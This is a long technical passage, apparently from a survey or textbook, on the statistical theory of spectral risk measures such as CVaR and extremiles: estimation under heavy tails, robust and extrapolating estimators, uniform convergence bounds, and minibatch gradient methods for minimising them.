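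Two published bounds conflict with this result. For losses with a finite moment of order above 2, Prashanth and Bhat bound the probability of an error by a term that falls exponentially in n for errors up to ‖s‖∞, and polynomially only for larger errors. Mulumudi and colleagues state a bound for the plug-in CVaR in which the error grows only with a power of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Pareto losses satisfy the assumptions of both, but one large loss can cause an error of any fixed size with a probability that falls only polynomially in n. The polynomial term must therefore apply to small errors too, and a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ requires a different estimator.

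The same sensitivity affects comparisons between models. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one of two models has a strictly lower true CVaR and the losses have finite moments only up to some order p between 1 and 2. Changing a single observation reverses which model has the lower estimated CVaR with probability at least of order n^(1−p)/(log n)².

A learner can't check a moment condition directly, since every finite sample has finite moments. The standard indirect check is Hill's estimator, which estimates γ = 1/a by dividing each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)-th largest and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The mean is finite if γ is below 1, and the variance is finite if γ is below 1/2. The standard error is about γ/√k, consistent with the rate that *Extreme expectile estimation for short-tailed data* (2022) gives for estimating γ from the top k values.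 Model A's three largest losses give an estimate of 1.21 with a standard error of 0.70, which is too imprecise to be useful. With k = 400 and an estimate of 0.35, the standard error is 0.02, and it is safe to conclude that the variance is finite if the estimate stays similar for other choices of k.

### Cutting off the largest losses

Pandey and colleagues extend their trapezoid estimator to normal and exponential losses by setting every loss above a threshold to zero before applying it. The threshold is √(2σ² log n) for normal losses with mean 0 and variance σ², and log(n)/λ for exponential losses with mean 1/λ. Because the threshold rises with n, the truncated part of the distribution contributes less and less to the risk.

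For normal losses, write C₁ and C₂ for the bounds on the spectrum and its slope, and e = ε − 2σC₁/√n for the error that remains after allowing for truncation. Their theorem then bounds the probability of an error above ε by

(2σ/e) × (√(2 log n) C₂ + √(2π) n C₁) × exp(−n c e²/(2C₁²)),

where c depends on the unknown density, as in the bounded case. The theorem holds only if the number of slices m in the trapezoid rule is at least

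(1/5) × √(σ_max/ε) × exp(n c ε²/(4C₁²)),

where σ_max is a known upper limit on σ.

The exponential in the second formula is half the size of the one that makes the first formula small, so a stronger guarantee needs exponentially more slices. For 100,000 standard normal losses under the exponential spectrum with ρ = 5, the estimator would need at least 2.2 billion slices to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, even though the quantile function has only 100,000 steps. The plug-in estimator uses no slices. It doesn't need truncation here either, because Prashanth and Bhat's exponential bounds cover normal losses. They also cover exponential losses when the error is moderate.

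Another problem is that the theorem for exponential losses, as printed, covers only errors above C₁(n + 1)/(λn), which never drops below the peak weight times the mean loss, however large n is. The n + 1 is probably a misprint for log n + 1, because losses above the threshold contribute (log n + 1)/(λn) to the mean.

Truncation also requires the learner to know σ or λ, although Pandey and colleagues write that the estimator doesn't receive this information. Setting large losses to zero is also a strange choice, because it moves the worst example to the bottom of the ranking. With exponential losses, truncation sets at least one loss to zero in 63% of samples.

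Capping the losses at a threshold B keeps the worst examples at the top. Mulumudi and colleagues use B = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), as in the two-model example above. With this choice, capping lowers the CVaR by at most M^(1/(1+λ)) n^(−λ/(1+λ))/(1 − q), which equals B/(n(1 − q)), the most that one capped loss can add to the estimate. The learner still has to guess M and λ, but a wrong guess affects only how many losses are capped.

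### A robust estimate from a split sample

Holland and Haress use the identity R(L) = E[L · s(F(L))], which turns a spectral risk into an ordinary mean. If the learner knew F, the weighted losses L · s(F(L)) would be independent draws with mean R, and any robust estimator of a mean would work. Since F is unknown, they split the N fresh losses in two:

1. Compute the empirical distribution function F̂ from one half.
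2. For each loss ℓ in the other half, compute the weighted loss x = ℓ · s(F̂(ℓ)).
3. Return the number a that minimises the sum of ψ((a − x)/b) over these weighted losses, where ψ is a smooth convex function and b > 0 is a scale.

If ψ(u) = u², step 3 gives the average. A robust ψ behaves like u² near zero and grows more slowly further out, which limits the influence of any single value. The scale b has to grow with the sample size, because a very small b makes the estimate close to a median. For skewed losses the median is far too low. For example, model A's median is 0.45 and its mean is 1.0.

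Let Λ be the steepest slope of the spectrum and M₂ the square root of E[L²]. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

2‖s‖∞M₂√(2(1 + log(2/δ))/N) + ΛM₂√(log(4/δ)/N).

The part with ‖s‖∞ is the error of the robust mean in step 3, and the part with Λ is the error from using F̂ instead of F. The bound requires only a finite second moment and depends on δ through a logarithm.

For the extremile of order 2 on exponential losses with mean 1, the 95% confidence bound on the error is about 23/√N, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires 54,000 losses. The normal approximation for the plug-in estimator gives an estimate of about 900. The bound is larger for steeper spectra. For the extremile of order 10, whose spectrum has a slope of up to 90, the Λ part of the bound is three times as large as the rest.

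The bound does not cover CVaR because its spectrum jumps at q, which makes Λ infinite. If F̂ puts a loss just above q when its true level is just below, the loss gets weight 1/(1 − q) instead of 0, however small the error in F̂. Λ is also infinite for extremiles of order between 1 and 2. Holland and Haress defend excluding CVaR because good methods for it already exist. To stay within the theorem, a learner can replace the jump with a ramp. For example, a spectrum that rises linearly from 0 at level 0.75 to 5 at level 0.85, and then stays at 5, is close to CVaR at level 0.8 and has a maximum slope of 50.

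The infinite Λ reflects a weakness of the method. With 1,000 losses in each half and q = 0.99, about ten losses in the second half should exceed the first half's 0.99-quantile, but the standard deviation of that count is 4.4, so the weights can easily add up to 1.4 instead of 1. The optimised-certainty-equivalent form of CVaR avoids this. The learner takes z as the q-quantile of one half and applies the robust estimate to z + max(L − z, 0)/(1 − q) on the other half. If z misses the true quantile by a small amount d, the expected value rises by only about f d²/(2(1 − q)), where f is the density there.

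### Medians across blocks

The median-of-means estimator also limits the effect of any one loss. It splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and returns the median of the averages, so one extreme loss affects only one average. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) uses 8 log(2/δ) blocks, rounded up, which is 30 for 95% confidence at any sample size. According to *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025), the error stays within a constant times τ√(log(1/δ)/n) if the variance τ² is finite. The sample mean has no such guarantee, and its error can grow like τ/√(δn). At δ = 0.001, the factor 1/√δ is 32, while the corresponding factor for normal data, √(2 log(2/δ)), is 3.9.

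The same idea works for any bounded spectrum and any loss with a finite moment of order above 2. Suppose n losses are split into ten equal blocks and the plug-in estimate is computed on each. If C/√n is the root-mean-square bound of Mehta and colleagues for n losses, then by Chebyshev's inequality each block's estimate has an error above 10C/√n with probability at most 0.1. The median of the ten estimates can have an error that large only if at least five of them do, which has a probability of at most about 0.0016. For the full-sample estimate, Chebyshev's inequality gives a larger error bound of 24.7C/√n at the same confidence.

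The median of block estimates has a drawback, which is that small blocks have a larger downward bias and a skewed distribution. Bartl and Eckstein's estimator for CVaR reduces this problem:

1. Compute the plug-in CVaR on the whole sample.
2. Compute it on each of many disjoint blocks.
3. Find a lower and an upper quantile of the block estimates, at levels between 0.35 and 0.65.
4. Return the whole-sample estimate if it lies between these two quantiles, and otherwise the nearer of them.

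On well-behaved data, this usually returns the plug-in estimate or something close to it. When one enormous loss distorts the plug-in estimate, it distorts the estimate from only one block, so the quantiles of the block estimates barely move.

The proof is similar to the ten-block argument. Let V be the large-sample variance from the previous section, and let D be the steepest slope of the quantile function near level q. With blocks of 11/ε² losses, each block estimate is within ε√V + 10Dε² of the true CVaR with probability at least 0.9. The probability that at least 30% of the blocks miss this range falls exponentially with the number of blocks. For ε below √(1 − q)/6 and n of at least 140/ε², the final estimate misses this range with probability at most exp(−nε²/700).

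This is the strongest known result for CVaR because its dependence on n, ε and V is the best possible. The D term is also unavoidable in general. It corresponds to the plug-in estimator's bias, which is larger where the density is low.

The theorem's constants are poor, as Bartl and Eckstein acknowledge. It guarantees 95% confidence only with at least about 755,000 losses at level 0.9, and about 7.5 million at level 0.99. However, in the Pareto simulation described above, with blocks of 250 and quantile levels 0.5 and 0.6, only 1,568 of the million samples gave the new estimator an error above 1, compared with 13,637 for the plug-in estimator. The new estimator's largest estimate was 7.83.

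The estimator also tolerates corrupted data. The guarantee still holds, with a weaker exponent, if an adversary changes up to nε²/140 losses. By contrast, changing a single loss can move the plug-in estimate by any amount. With K corrupted losses, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of √(VK/n).

Like trimming, this protection can hide real failures as well as mislabelled examples, so I would report the plug-in estimate next to the robust one and inspect the highest-loss examples whenever the two differ noticeably.

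Bartl and Eckstein expect their method to extend to distortion risk measures, which would include the other spectral risks, but they don't prove it. The ten-block argument is a cruder substitute that requires an assumption slightly stronger than finite variance.

### Extrapolating past the largest loss

All of these estimators need losses from the tail. For CVaR at level 0.99, a sample of 250 losses has about three in the tail, and Bartl and Eckstein conclude that purely nonparametric methods must fail in that case. The remaining option is to assume a shape for the tail.

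Extreme value theory supplies one. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) describes its basic result, that the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, provided the excesses have a limiting distribution at all. An excess is larger than y with probability (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ), where β sets the scale and γ the heaviness of the tail. *Efficient global estimation of conditional-value-at-risk through stochastic kriging and extreme value theory* (2024) fits such a model to the losses above u and extrapolates CVaR from it. If k of n losses exceed u, the extrapolated values for γ between 0 and 1 are

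Q(q) = u + (β/γ)[(k/(n(1 − q)))^γ − 1],

CVaR(q) = (Q(q) + β − γu)/(1 − γ).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 losses exceed u = 10 and that the fit gives γ = 0.35 and β = 3.5. At level 0.999, the plug-in CVaR is the largest loss. If the fit were exactly right, that loss would be below 45 in half of all samples. The formula gives Q = 39 and CVaR = 60. However, the standard error of γ is about 0.05, and the CVaR would be 46 with γ = 0.30 and β = 3.0, or 80 with γ = 0.40 and β = 4.0.

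The error in γ matters so much because the formula raises the extrapolation factor k/(n(1 − q)), here 50, to the power γ. An error of 0.05 in γ changes the quantile by about 0.05 × log 50, or 20%. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) proves more generally, for financial returns, that at extreme levels the error in the tail index determines the limiting distribution of both the VaR and CVaR estimates, and that extrapolation slows their convergence by a logarithmic factor.

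Extrapolation can still be better for small samples. In simulations for *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (2022), an extrapolating estimator of the mean of the worst 1% had smaller errors than the usual estimator when data were scarce, though the paper doesn't prove that the extrapolating estimator is consistent.

For a general spectrum s, the learner can use the sample quantiles up to level 1 − k/n and the fitted quantiles above it, and integrate both against s. This is rarely worth the effort for mild spectra, because they put little weight on the tail. For example, the extremile of order 2 puts only 2% of its weight on the worst 1% of cases.

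The fitted tail describes only the kinds of failure that appear above the threshold in the sample. If one input in a thousand is of a type on which the model fails completely, 78% of samples of 250 inputs contain none of that type, and tails fitted to those samples don't reflect the failure.

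## Guarantees for a model chosen by minimising the estimate

The guarantees so far apply to one model, fixed before anyone sees the losses. Training computes the plug-in estimate R̂ for many models on the same sample and keeps the model with the lowest value, which is often low partly by luck.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess yes-or-no labels at random, and a learner tests them all on the same 100 examples. Each has an error rate of 50%, so with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its true CVaR at level 0.5 is 1. A given classifier makes 34 or fewer errors with probability 0.0009, but the best of the 1,000 typically makes about 34, so its estimated CVaR is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

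A guarantee for the chosen model therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, which is called uniform convergence. For one model, the largest vertical gap between the empirical distribution function F̂ and the true F exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For m models, the probability that any gap exceeds ε is at most the sum of these bounds, 2m exp(−2nε²). With 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.14 for one classifier fixed in advance, 0.23 for all 1,000 and 0.30 for a million. The bound on the gap grows slowly with m, but this argument gives no bound for infinitely many candidates, and even a linear model has infinitely many possible weight vectors.

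### How much a class of models can fit

For infinite classes, the usual replacements for m are Rademacher complexity and VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random noise. Each of the n examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and we find the model in the class with the largest average of loss times sign. The complexity is the expected value of this largest average. It is 0 for a class with a single model. It is 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones as losses, because some model always has loss 1 on exactly the plus examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a class can't fit random noise well, its performance on the training sample reliably predicts its true performance.

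The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "x is at least c" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule answers yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. If the VC dimension is ν, the class can produce at most (n + 1)^ν combinations of answers on n points. For ν = 3 and n = 100, that is about a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

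For a spectral risk, the relevant rules have the form "the loss of model h on this example is at most r", with one rule for each model h and threshold r. For a given model, F̂(r) is the share of the sample that satisfies the rule. Khim and colleagues show that in logistic regression with d inputs these rules have VC dimension at most d + 2. The logistic loss is at most r exactly when y(θ·x + b) is above some cutoff, where y is the label (+1 or −1), θ the weight vector and b the intercept. This is a linear condition on d + 2 numbers, namely the d coordinates of yx, y itself and a constant. In linear regression with squared error, the loss is at most r when the output lies within a band around the prediction, and the VC dimension is at most a constant times d.

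### Rates that depend on the weighting

Khim and colleagues assume that the losses lie between 0 and B and that the threshold rules have finite VC dimension. Their bound on the largest error of R̂ over the class shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the weighting has a bounded slope. For weightings of bounded variation, which include CVaR and trimmed means, the best rate they obtain is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

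They work out both cases for logistic regression, with inputs uniform in a ball of radius 1 and weight vectors whose length lies between two positive constants r₁ and r₂. The lower limit r₁ is needed because the proof approximates the set of all loss distributions by finitely many of them. As the weight vector shrinks to zero, every example's loss approaches log 2 and the distribution function approaches a single step, which makes this approximation impossible.

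Khim and colleagues suspected that the slower rate could be improved. They simulated logistic and linear regression with one input and measured the largest error over a grid of models for samples of 20 to 22,100. The error shrank at similar rates for the mean, CVaR at level 0.9, a trimmed mean and a smooth weighting. The evidence is weaker at the largest sample sizes, because they approximated the true risks using only 20,000 draws.

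### Every loss distribution at once

Liu and colleagues take a different route and bound the gap between F̂ and F for all models before they consider any particular risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap over all models and all thresholds is at most

2𝓡 + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the threshold rules, computed with the absolute value of the signed average. This requires no limit on the size of the losses.

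To bound 𝓡, they introduce permutation complexity, which is the smallest number of orderings of the examples needed so that, for every model in the class, at least one of them sorts its losses. Suppose the model is a constant prediction w and the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 3. The order of the absolute errors changes only when w passes the midpoint between two outputs, here 0.5, 1.5 or 2, so four orderings are enough for infinitely many models. With n outputs, at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 orderings are needed, or 4,951 for n = 100.

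Liu and colleagues consider three examples and a class that can produce all eight patterns of zero and one losses. They count four orderings, but three are enough to sort every pattern. An ordering sorts a pattern if it puts the examples with zero loss first, and every possible set of zero-loss examples comes first in at least one of the orderings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

For a fixed ordering, each threshold rule outputs yes for the first k examples and no for the rest. The signed sums are then the successive positions of one random walk, and N orderings give N walks. The bound that Liu and colleagues print, 𝓡 ≤ √(log(4N)/(2n)), is slightly too small. For one model and one example, 𝓡 is 1 but the formula gives 0.83. A standard inequality for the maximum of a random walk gives √(2(log(2N) + 1)/n) instead, which has the same rate. If N grows like a power of n, then 𝓡 shrinks like √(log n/n).

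If the class has finite VC dimension ν, a finer argument called chaining gives a slightly better rate, √(ν/n). *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) replaces the VC dimension with Talagrand's γ₁ functional, which describes the geometry of the class.

### The fast rate for every bounded spectrum

We get from the distribution functions to the spectral risk in four steps. Let S(t) be the integral of the spectrum from 0 to t.

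1. For losses between 0 and B, the spectral risk of a model is the integral of 1 − S(F(x)) over x from 0 to B. The plug-in estimate is the same integral with F̂ in place of F. Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization*, prove this identity for any bounded weighting.
2. The slope of S is never more than the peak weight, so S(F̂(x)) and S(F(x)) differ by at most ‖s‖∞ × |F̂(x) − F(x)|.
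3. The interval has length B, so the error of R̂ is at most B × ‖s‖∞ × the largest gap between F̂ and F.
4. Taking the largest gap over all models gives an error of at most B‖s‖∞(2𝓡 + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))) for every model in the class.

For a class with finite VC dimension, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) for every bounded spectrum, including that of CVaR. The jump in CVaR's spectrum doesn't affect this rate because S has only a kink there. The proof doesn't require s to be non-decreasing, so the same rate holds for trimmed means. Liu and colleagues state an equivalent result for distortion functions with a bounded slope. The limit r₁ in the logistic-regression example is also no longer necessary.

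The n^(−1/4) rate thus comes from the method of the earlier proof. Khim and colleagues write the risk as an average of weighted losses, so they have to bound the error in the weights, which they measure by its root mean square. Suppose F̂ is too high by 0.01 near the CVaR threshold. About 1% of the examples then get a weight of 1/(1 − q) when they should get 0. The average error in the weights is 0.01/(1 − q), but the root mean square is 0.1/(1 − q), which is proportional to the square root of the error in F̂. Since the error in F̂ shrinks like n^(−1/2), its square root shrinks like n^(−1/4).

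The misweighted examples also have losses close to the threshold, so misweighting them hardly affects the CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues give an expansion that quantifies this for all models at once. If the losses have a positive density near the threshold, the error of the plug-in CVaR equals the error in the sample mean of max(L − z, 0)/(1 − q), where z is the true threshold, plus a remainder of order log n/n. Estimating the threshold therefore adds little error in large samples. The remainder is larger if the density is zero at the threshold.

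The gap between F̂ and F does not depend on the spectrum, so one event of probability 1 − δ covers all spectra as well as all models. A learner can look at the training losses, change the level of CVaR from 0.9 to 0.8 and still use the bound. Liu and colleagues extend this to Hölder risks, whose values at two distribution functions differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between the functions. Their simultaneous guarantee is for bounded losses and power 1, with distance measured as the largest gap between the two functions. Besides spectral risks, this family includes the variance, optimised certainty equivalents and the risk measures of prospect theory. It excludes VaR, because a tiny change in the distribution function can make VaR jump.

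### Bounds that don't depend on the number of inputs

The constants can be very large. For example, in logistic regression with ten input features, input vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most 5, the largest possible loss is log(1 + e⁵), about 5. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5 for CVaR at level 0.9, the gap between the distribution functions must be at most 0.01. For one fixed model, 18,500 examples guarantee this gap with 95% confidence. Covering all weight vectors, using the count of (n + 1)¹² combinations, takes about 35 million examples.

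Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, avoid the threshold rules for CVaR and other optimised certainty equivalents. Their bound uses the Rademacher complexity of the losses themselves. Maurer and colleagues use the same method for the mean of the smallest losses, because they want to ignore outliers in clustering and similar problems. Subtracting every loss from B exchanges the smallest and the largest, so their theorem also covers CVaR. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every model is at most

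(1/(1 − q)) × [2𝓡_loss + (B/√n)(2 + √(log(2/δ)/2))].

For linear models, if the loss changes no faster than the prediction, 𝓡_loss is at most the largest weight norm times the largest input norm, divided by √n. In the logistic example this bound is 5/√n, and about 290,000 examples are enough, regardless of the number of input features.

The bound extends to every bounded spectrum, with ‖s‖∞ in place of 1/(1 − q). The error in CVaR at level β is at most 1/(1 − β) times the largest gap, over all thresholds z, between the sample mean and the true mean of max(L − z, 0). This gap does not depend on β. A spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs with weights (1 − β)s′(β), plus s(0) on the mean, so the factors of 1 − β cancel and the remaining weights add up to ‖s‖∞. Maurer and colleagues also prove a bound for general weightings that depends on the slope of the weighting, but for spectra this argument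 removes that dependence.

Neither kind of bound helps with a network that can memorise its training set. A network that can fit arbitrary labels can produce low losses on any chosen subset of the examples and high losses on the others, so the Rademacher complexity of its threshold rules is about 1/2. The bound on the gap then exceeds 1, which is uninformative because the gap between any two distribution functions is at most 1. For such models these results don't explain why training works, and the learner needs held-out data.

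### From uniform convergence to excess risk

Let h* be the model with the lowest true risk in the class, let ĥ be the model with the lowest estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within Δ of the true risk. Then:

- R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + Δ, because the guarantee covers ĥ.
- R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*), because ĥ minimises the estimate.
- R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + Δ, because the guarantee covers h*.

Together these give R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2Δ, so the excess risk, R(ĥ) − R(h*), is at most twice the uniform error. If the training algorithm stops at a model whose estimate is η above the minimum, the excess risk is at most 2Δ + η. The result compares ĥ only with other models in the class, which may all be poor.

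Only the bound on R(ĥ) needs uniform convergence, since h* doesn't depend on the sample. The plug-in estimate is also too low on average for a fixed model, so the average of R̂(h*) is at most R(h*).

The true mean loss of ĥ is at most R(ĥ), because the mean is never larger than a spectral risk. If the class contains a model with almost no loss, ĥ therefore has a low mean loss once the sample is large enough. Lee and colleagues prove a sharper bound on the mean loss, in which the choice of risk measure hardly matters when the class contains such a model.

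The rate n^(−1/2) is a worst case over distributions. If there are m models and the risk of h* is lower than that of every other model by at least D, the learner picks h* whenever every risk estimate has an error below D/2. The probability of picking another model is at most 2m exp(−nD²/(2B²‖s‖∞²)), which falls exponentially in n. With five models, losses between 0 and 1, CVaR at level 0.9, D = 0.2 and 50,000 examples, this probability is below 0.05%.

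A low variance can also tighten the guarantee. For clustering and subspace models, with weightings of bounded slope, Maurer and colleagues give a bound in which the complexity of the class multiplies the variance of the estimate. If that variance is zero, the part containing the complexity shrinks like log n/n, although another part still shrinks like n^(−1/2). Their weightings ignore the largest losses, which makes a tiny variance plausible. A spectral risk puts the most weight on those losses, so it will benefit less often.

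### Unbounded losses

Without an upper limit B, a small gap between distribution functions no longer implies a small error in the risk. Mulumudi and colleagues replace the limit with a bound M on E[L^(1+λ)] for every model, with λ between 0 and 1. For a class of pseudo-dimension d, a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions, they state that the model with the lowest plug-in CVaR has an excess risk of at most

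(C/(1 − q)) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where C depends only on λ. They also prove a lower bound that falls at the same power of n for any learning method. For training examples that depend on each other over time, with a dependence that dies out exponentially, they replace n by n/log n.

As with their bound for a single model, the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ can't be right for the plug-in estimate. One very large loss can reverse the estimated ranking of two models, and the probability of this falls only polynomially in n.

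Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises the capped CVaR from the previous section, which removes this problem. The excess risk of its chosen model is at most

(4/(1 − q)) × 𝓡_loss + (c/(1 − q)) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

where c is 1/λ + √(8 log(1/δ)) + (2/3) log(1/δ). A further version tolerates corrupted examples by combining the cap with medians across blocks, but they say that the search it requires is feasible only in low dimensions.

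Certifying that the chosen model ĥ has a low risk is easier than showing that it is close to the best model, h*. Rare large losses make the estimate for h* too high, so the learner may reject h*. Certifying ĥ only requires ruling out an estimate that is far too low, which non-negative losses seldom cause even if their variance is infinite. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) proves such a one-sided bound for the average loss of every model in a class. It assumes a finite p-th moment, with p above 1 and at most 2, and needs no cap on the losses. The bound contains the Rademacher complexity and depends on 1/δ only through (log(1/δ))^((p−1)/p).

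This result carries over to CVaR. Let ẑ be the sample threshold. The sample CVaR is ẑ plus the sample mean of max(L − ẑ, 0)/(1 − q), and the true CVaR is at most ẑ plus the true mean of the same quantity. The true CVaR can therefore exceed the estimate by at most 1/(1 − q) times the amount by which the sample mean of max(L − ẑ, 0) falls below its true mean. The one-sided bound applies because max(L − ẑ, 0) is non-negative and never larger than L, though the class is slightly richer because it now includes the threshold. The earlier mixture argument extends the bound to other spectra, so a learner can use the plain plug-in estimate to bound the risk of ĥ from above.

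### When training finds only a critical point

For a neural network, the losses are not convex in the parameters, and training can stop far from the global minimum. The bound R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ still holds for any model that training produces, because uniform convergence doesn't depend on convexity. The comparison with h* is no longer informative, because η is unknown and may be large.

*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (Le, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee. A subgradient is a generalised slope that equals the gradient where the objective is smooth and can be any average of the nearby gradients at a kink. A critical point is one where zero is a subgradient, as at a local minimum. Inside the region the learner searches, these are the points where a subgradient method can settle.

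Le proves that the critical points of the plug-in spectral risk approach those of the true spectral risk as the sample grows. For any tolerance ε, once n is large enough, every critical point of the plug-in objective in a bounded, closed and convex region lies within ε of a true critical point. The subgradients also approach true subgradients at nearby parameters. The conditions are:

- The spectrum is bounded and continuous except on a negligible set of levels, so CVaR qualifies.
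- The loss is differentiable in the parameters, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the parameters and the example.
- The sizes of the loss and its gradient have slightly more than one finite moment.

The proof uses the worst-case reweighting of the data, which matches the largest weights to the largest losses. A subgradient is the average of the examples' gradients under an optimal matching. When losses tie, there are several optimal matchings, and they give different subgradients. As n grows, the optimal matchings for the sample approach optimal matchings for the population, so the sample subgradients approach population subgradients.

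The theorem gives no rate, so we can't tell from it whether a million examples are enough. It also doesn't guarantee that every true critical point has a counterpart in the sample, and the critical point that training finds may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

The smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLU units, which compute max(x, 0) and so have kinks in their parameters. Le shows what can go wrong without smoothness, using an objective that is not a spectral risk. It is the 1-Wasserstein distance between a model's outputs and a target distribution, and the model has a single parameter θ. At θ = 0, three quarters of the outputs have the same distribution as their targets, and the model shifts them by max(θ, 0). The other quarter sit 2 above their target, and the model shifts them by θ. Near zero the true objective is

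0.75 × max(θ, 0) + 0.25 × |2 + θ|,

which rises with a slope of 0.25 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Zero is not a critical point.

In a sample, the slope to the right of zero depends on the share of sorted outputs that lie above their counterparts among the sorted targets. By chance, one sample can lie above the other over long stretches, so this share doesn't settle at a half as n grows. Instead, the slope's distribution approaches a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 1. The slope is negative in about a third of large samples, and the sample objective then rises up to zero, falls just after it and rises again, creating a local minimum that the true objective lacks. Le's simulations with 10,000 draws show such minima.

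A spectral risk doesn't contain the absolute differences that add kinks to this objective, so the example doesn't show that ReLU networks trained on a spectral risk have spurious minima. However, Le's theorem doesn't rule out such minima.

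## Algorithms for minimising spectral risk

To lower the plug-in risk, training needs a direction in which to move the model's parameters w. For the average loss, the direction comes from the average of the examples' gradients. For a spectral risk it comes from a weighted average, and the weights depend on how the losses rank at the current w:

1. Compute the loss of every training example.
2. Sort the losses.
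3. Give the example with the i-th smallest loss the weight σᵢ.
4. Add up the weighted gradients.

Mehta and colleagues prove that the sum is a subgradient if the individual losses are convex, and Le shows the same for smooth losses that are not convex. If no two losses are equal, the sum is the ordinary gradient, and the procedure can ignore the sorting when it differentiates because a small change in w leaves the order unchanged. With automatic differentiation, the learner only has to sort the losses, take their dot product with the σ's and compute the gradient.

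Each step requires computing n losses and n gradients and sorting the losses. The sort takes on the order of n log n operations, but most of the computation goes into the gradients.

The kinks at ties cause a second difficulty. The earlier model predicts a single number w for two examples with correct outputs 1 and −1. CVaR at level 0.5 puts all the weight on the larger squared loss, so the objective is (|w| + 1)², which is smallest at w = 0, where the two losses tie. With a step size fixed at 0.1, the method ends up alternating between w = 1/9 and w = −1/9. The step size has to shrink for the method to converge, which makes it slow.

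Liu and colleagues use the same rank-weighted gradient, derived from the distortion function, and add a little random noise at each step so that w never lands exactly on a tie. They prove that the average squared length of the gradient over T steps falls at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that the objective's gradient changes at a bounded rate, which is false at a kink such as w = 0 in the example above, where the slope jumps from −2 to 2. Avoiding exact ties doesn't help in that example, because the alternating iterates never land on one.

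### What minibatches minimise

Ordinary training avoids computing all n gradients at each step by using a small random batch of m examples. This works for the average loss because the batch's average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. For a spectral risk, the natural minibatch method sorts the m losses, computes m weights from the spectrum and takes a step using the weighted gradient. The resulting gradient estimate is biased because an example's rank within a batch does not reliably indicate its rank in the training set.

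Model A's ten losses have a CVaR of 1.76 at level 0.5, but small batches have a lower CVaR on average. In a batch of one, the single loss has weight 1, so the average over batches is 1.0, the plain mean of the losses. In a batch of two, the larger loss gets all the weight, and the average over all pairs is 1.66. For batches of four, the average is 1.73.

This error differs between models, so it can change which model appears best. Of the two models in the section on choosing the weighting, C has the lower CVaR at level 0.5, but D has the lower estimated risk with batches of one because its mean is lower.

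The average of the batch estimates is itself a spectral risk with a milder spectrum. For CVaR at level 0.99, the estimate from a batch of 64 is the largest loss in the batch, so on a large training set the method minimises the extremile of order 64. This gives the worst 1% of cases 47% of the weight instead of all of it.

Mehta and colleagues bound the damage for convex losses that change at a rate of at most G as w moves, with a regulariser (μ/2)‖w‖² that penalises large parameters. After T steps, the expected excess over the lowest achievable regularised risk is at most

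2√2 × C × B × √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) + 2G²(1 + log T)/(μT).

Only the second term goes to zero with more training. In the first term, C is the largest gap between the spectrum and 1, which is 0.58 for the exponential spectrum with ρ = 1, 1 for CVaR at level 0.5 and 9 for CVaR at level 0.9. B is the largest loss that any example can have while w stays within G/μ of zero. Larger batches, a flatter spectrum and stronger regularisation, which lowers B, all shrink the first term. The bound is loose. With losses of up to 5.0 and batches of two from ten examples, the first term is at least 9.4 for CVaR at level 0.5, which is more than the largest loss.

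### Minibatches without bias

For some spectra, changing the weights removes the bias within a batch. The distinct-pairs weights from the section on estimation do this for the extremile of order 2. On model A's losses, estimates from batches of four average 1.50 with the plug-in weights and 1.66 with the distinct-pairs weights, which equals the distinct-pairs estimate from all ten losses. For an extremile of any whole order r up to the batch size m, the corrected weight of the j-th smallest loss in the batch is the number of ways to choose r − 1 of the j − 1 smaller losses, divided by the number of ways to choose r of the m losses.

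CVaR has no such weights, but it can be written as a minimum over a threshold z. The learner can therefore treat z as one more parameter and minimise the average of z + max(L − z, 0)/(1 − q) over w and z together. Because this is an ordinary average, batches of any size give unbiased estimates of it. At z = 0.45, even the estimates from batches of one drawn from model A's losses average exactly 1.76. Holland and Haress note that stochastic subgradient methods for CVaR need on the order of ε^(−2) examples to reach an excess risk of ε. However, the gradients are noisy at high levels. At level 0.99, examples below the threshold contribute nothing to the gradient for w and the others are weighted 100-fold, so 53% of batches of 64 contain no example that contributes. A spectrum with several steps needs one threshold for each step.

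### Training on a stream of fresh examples
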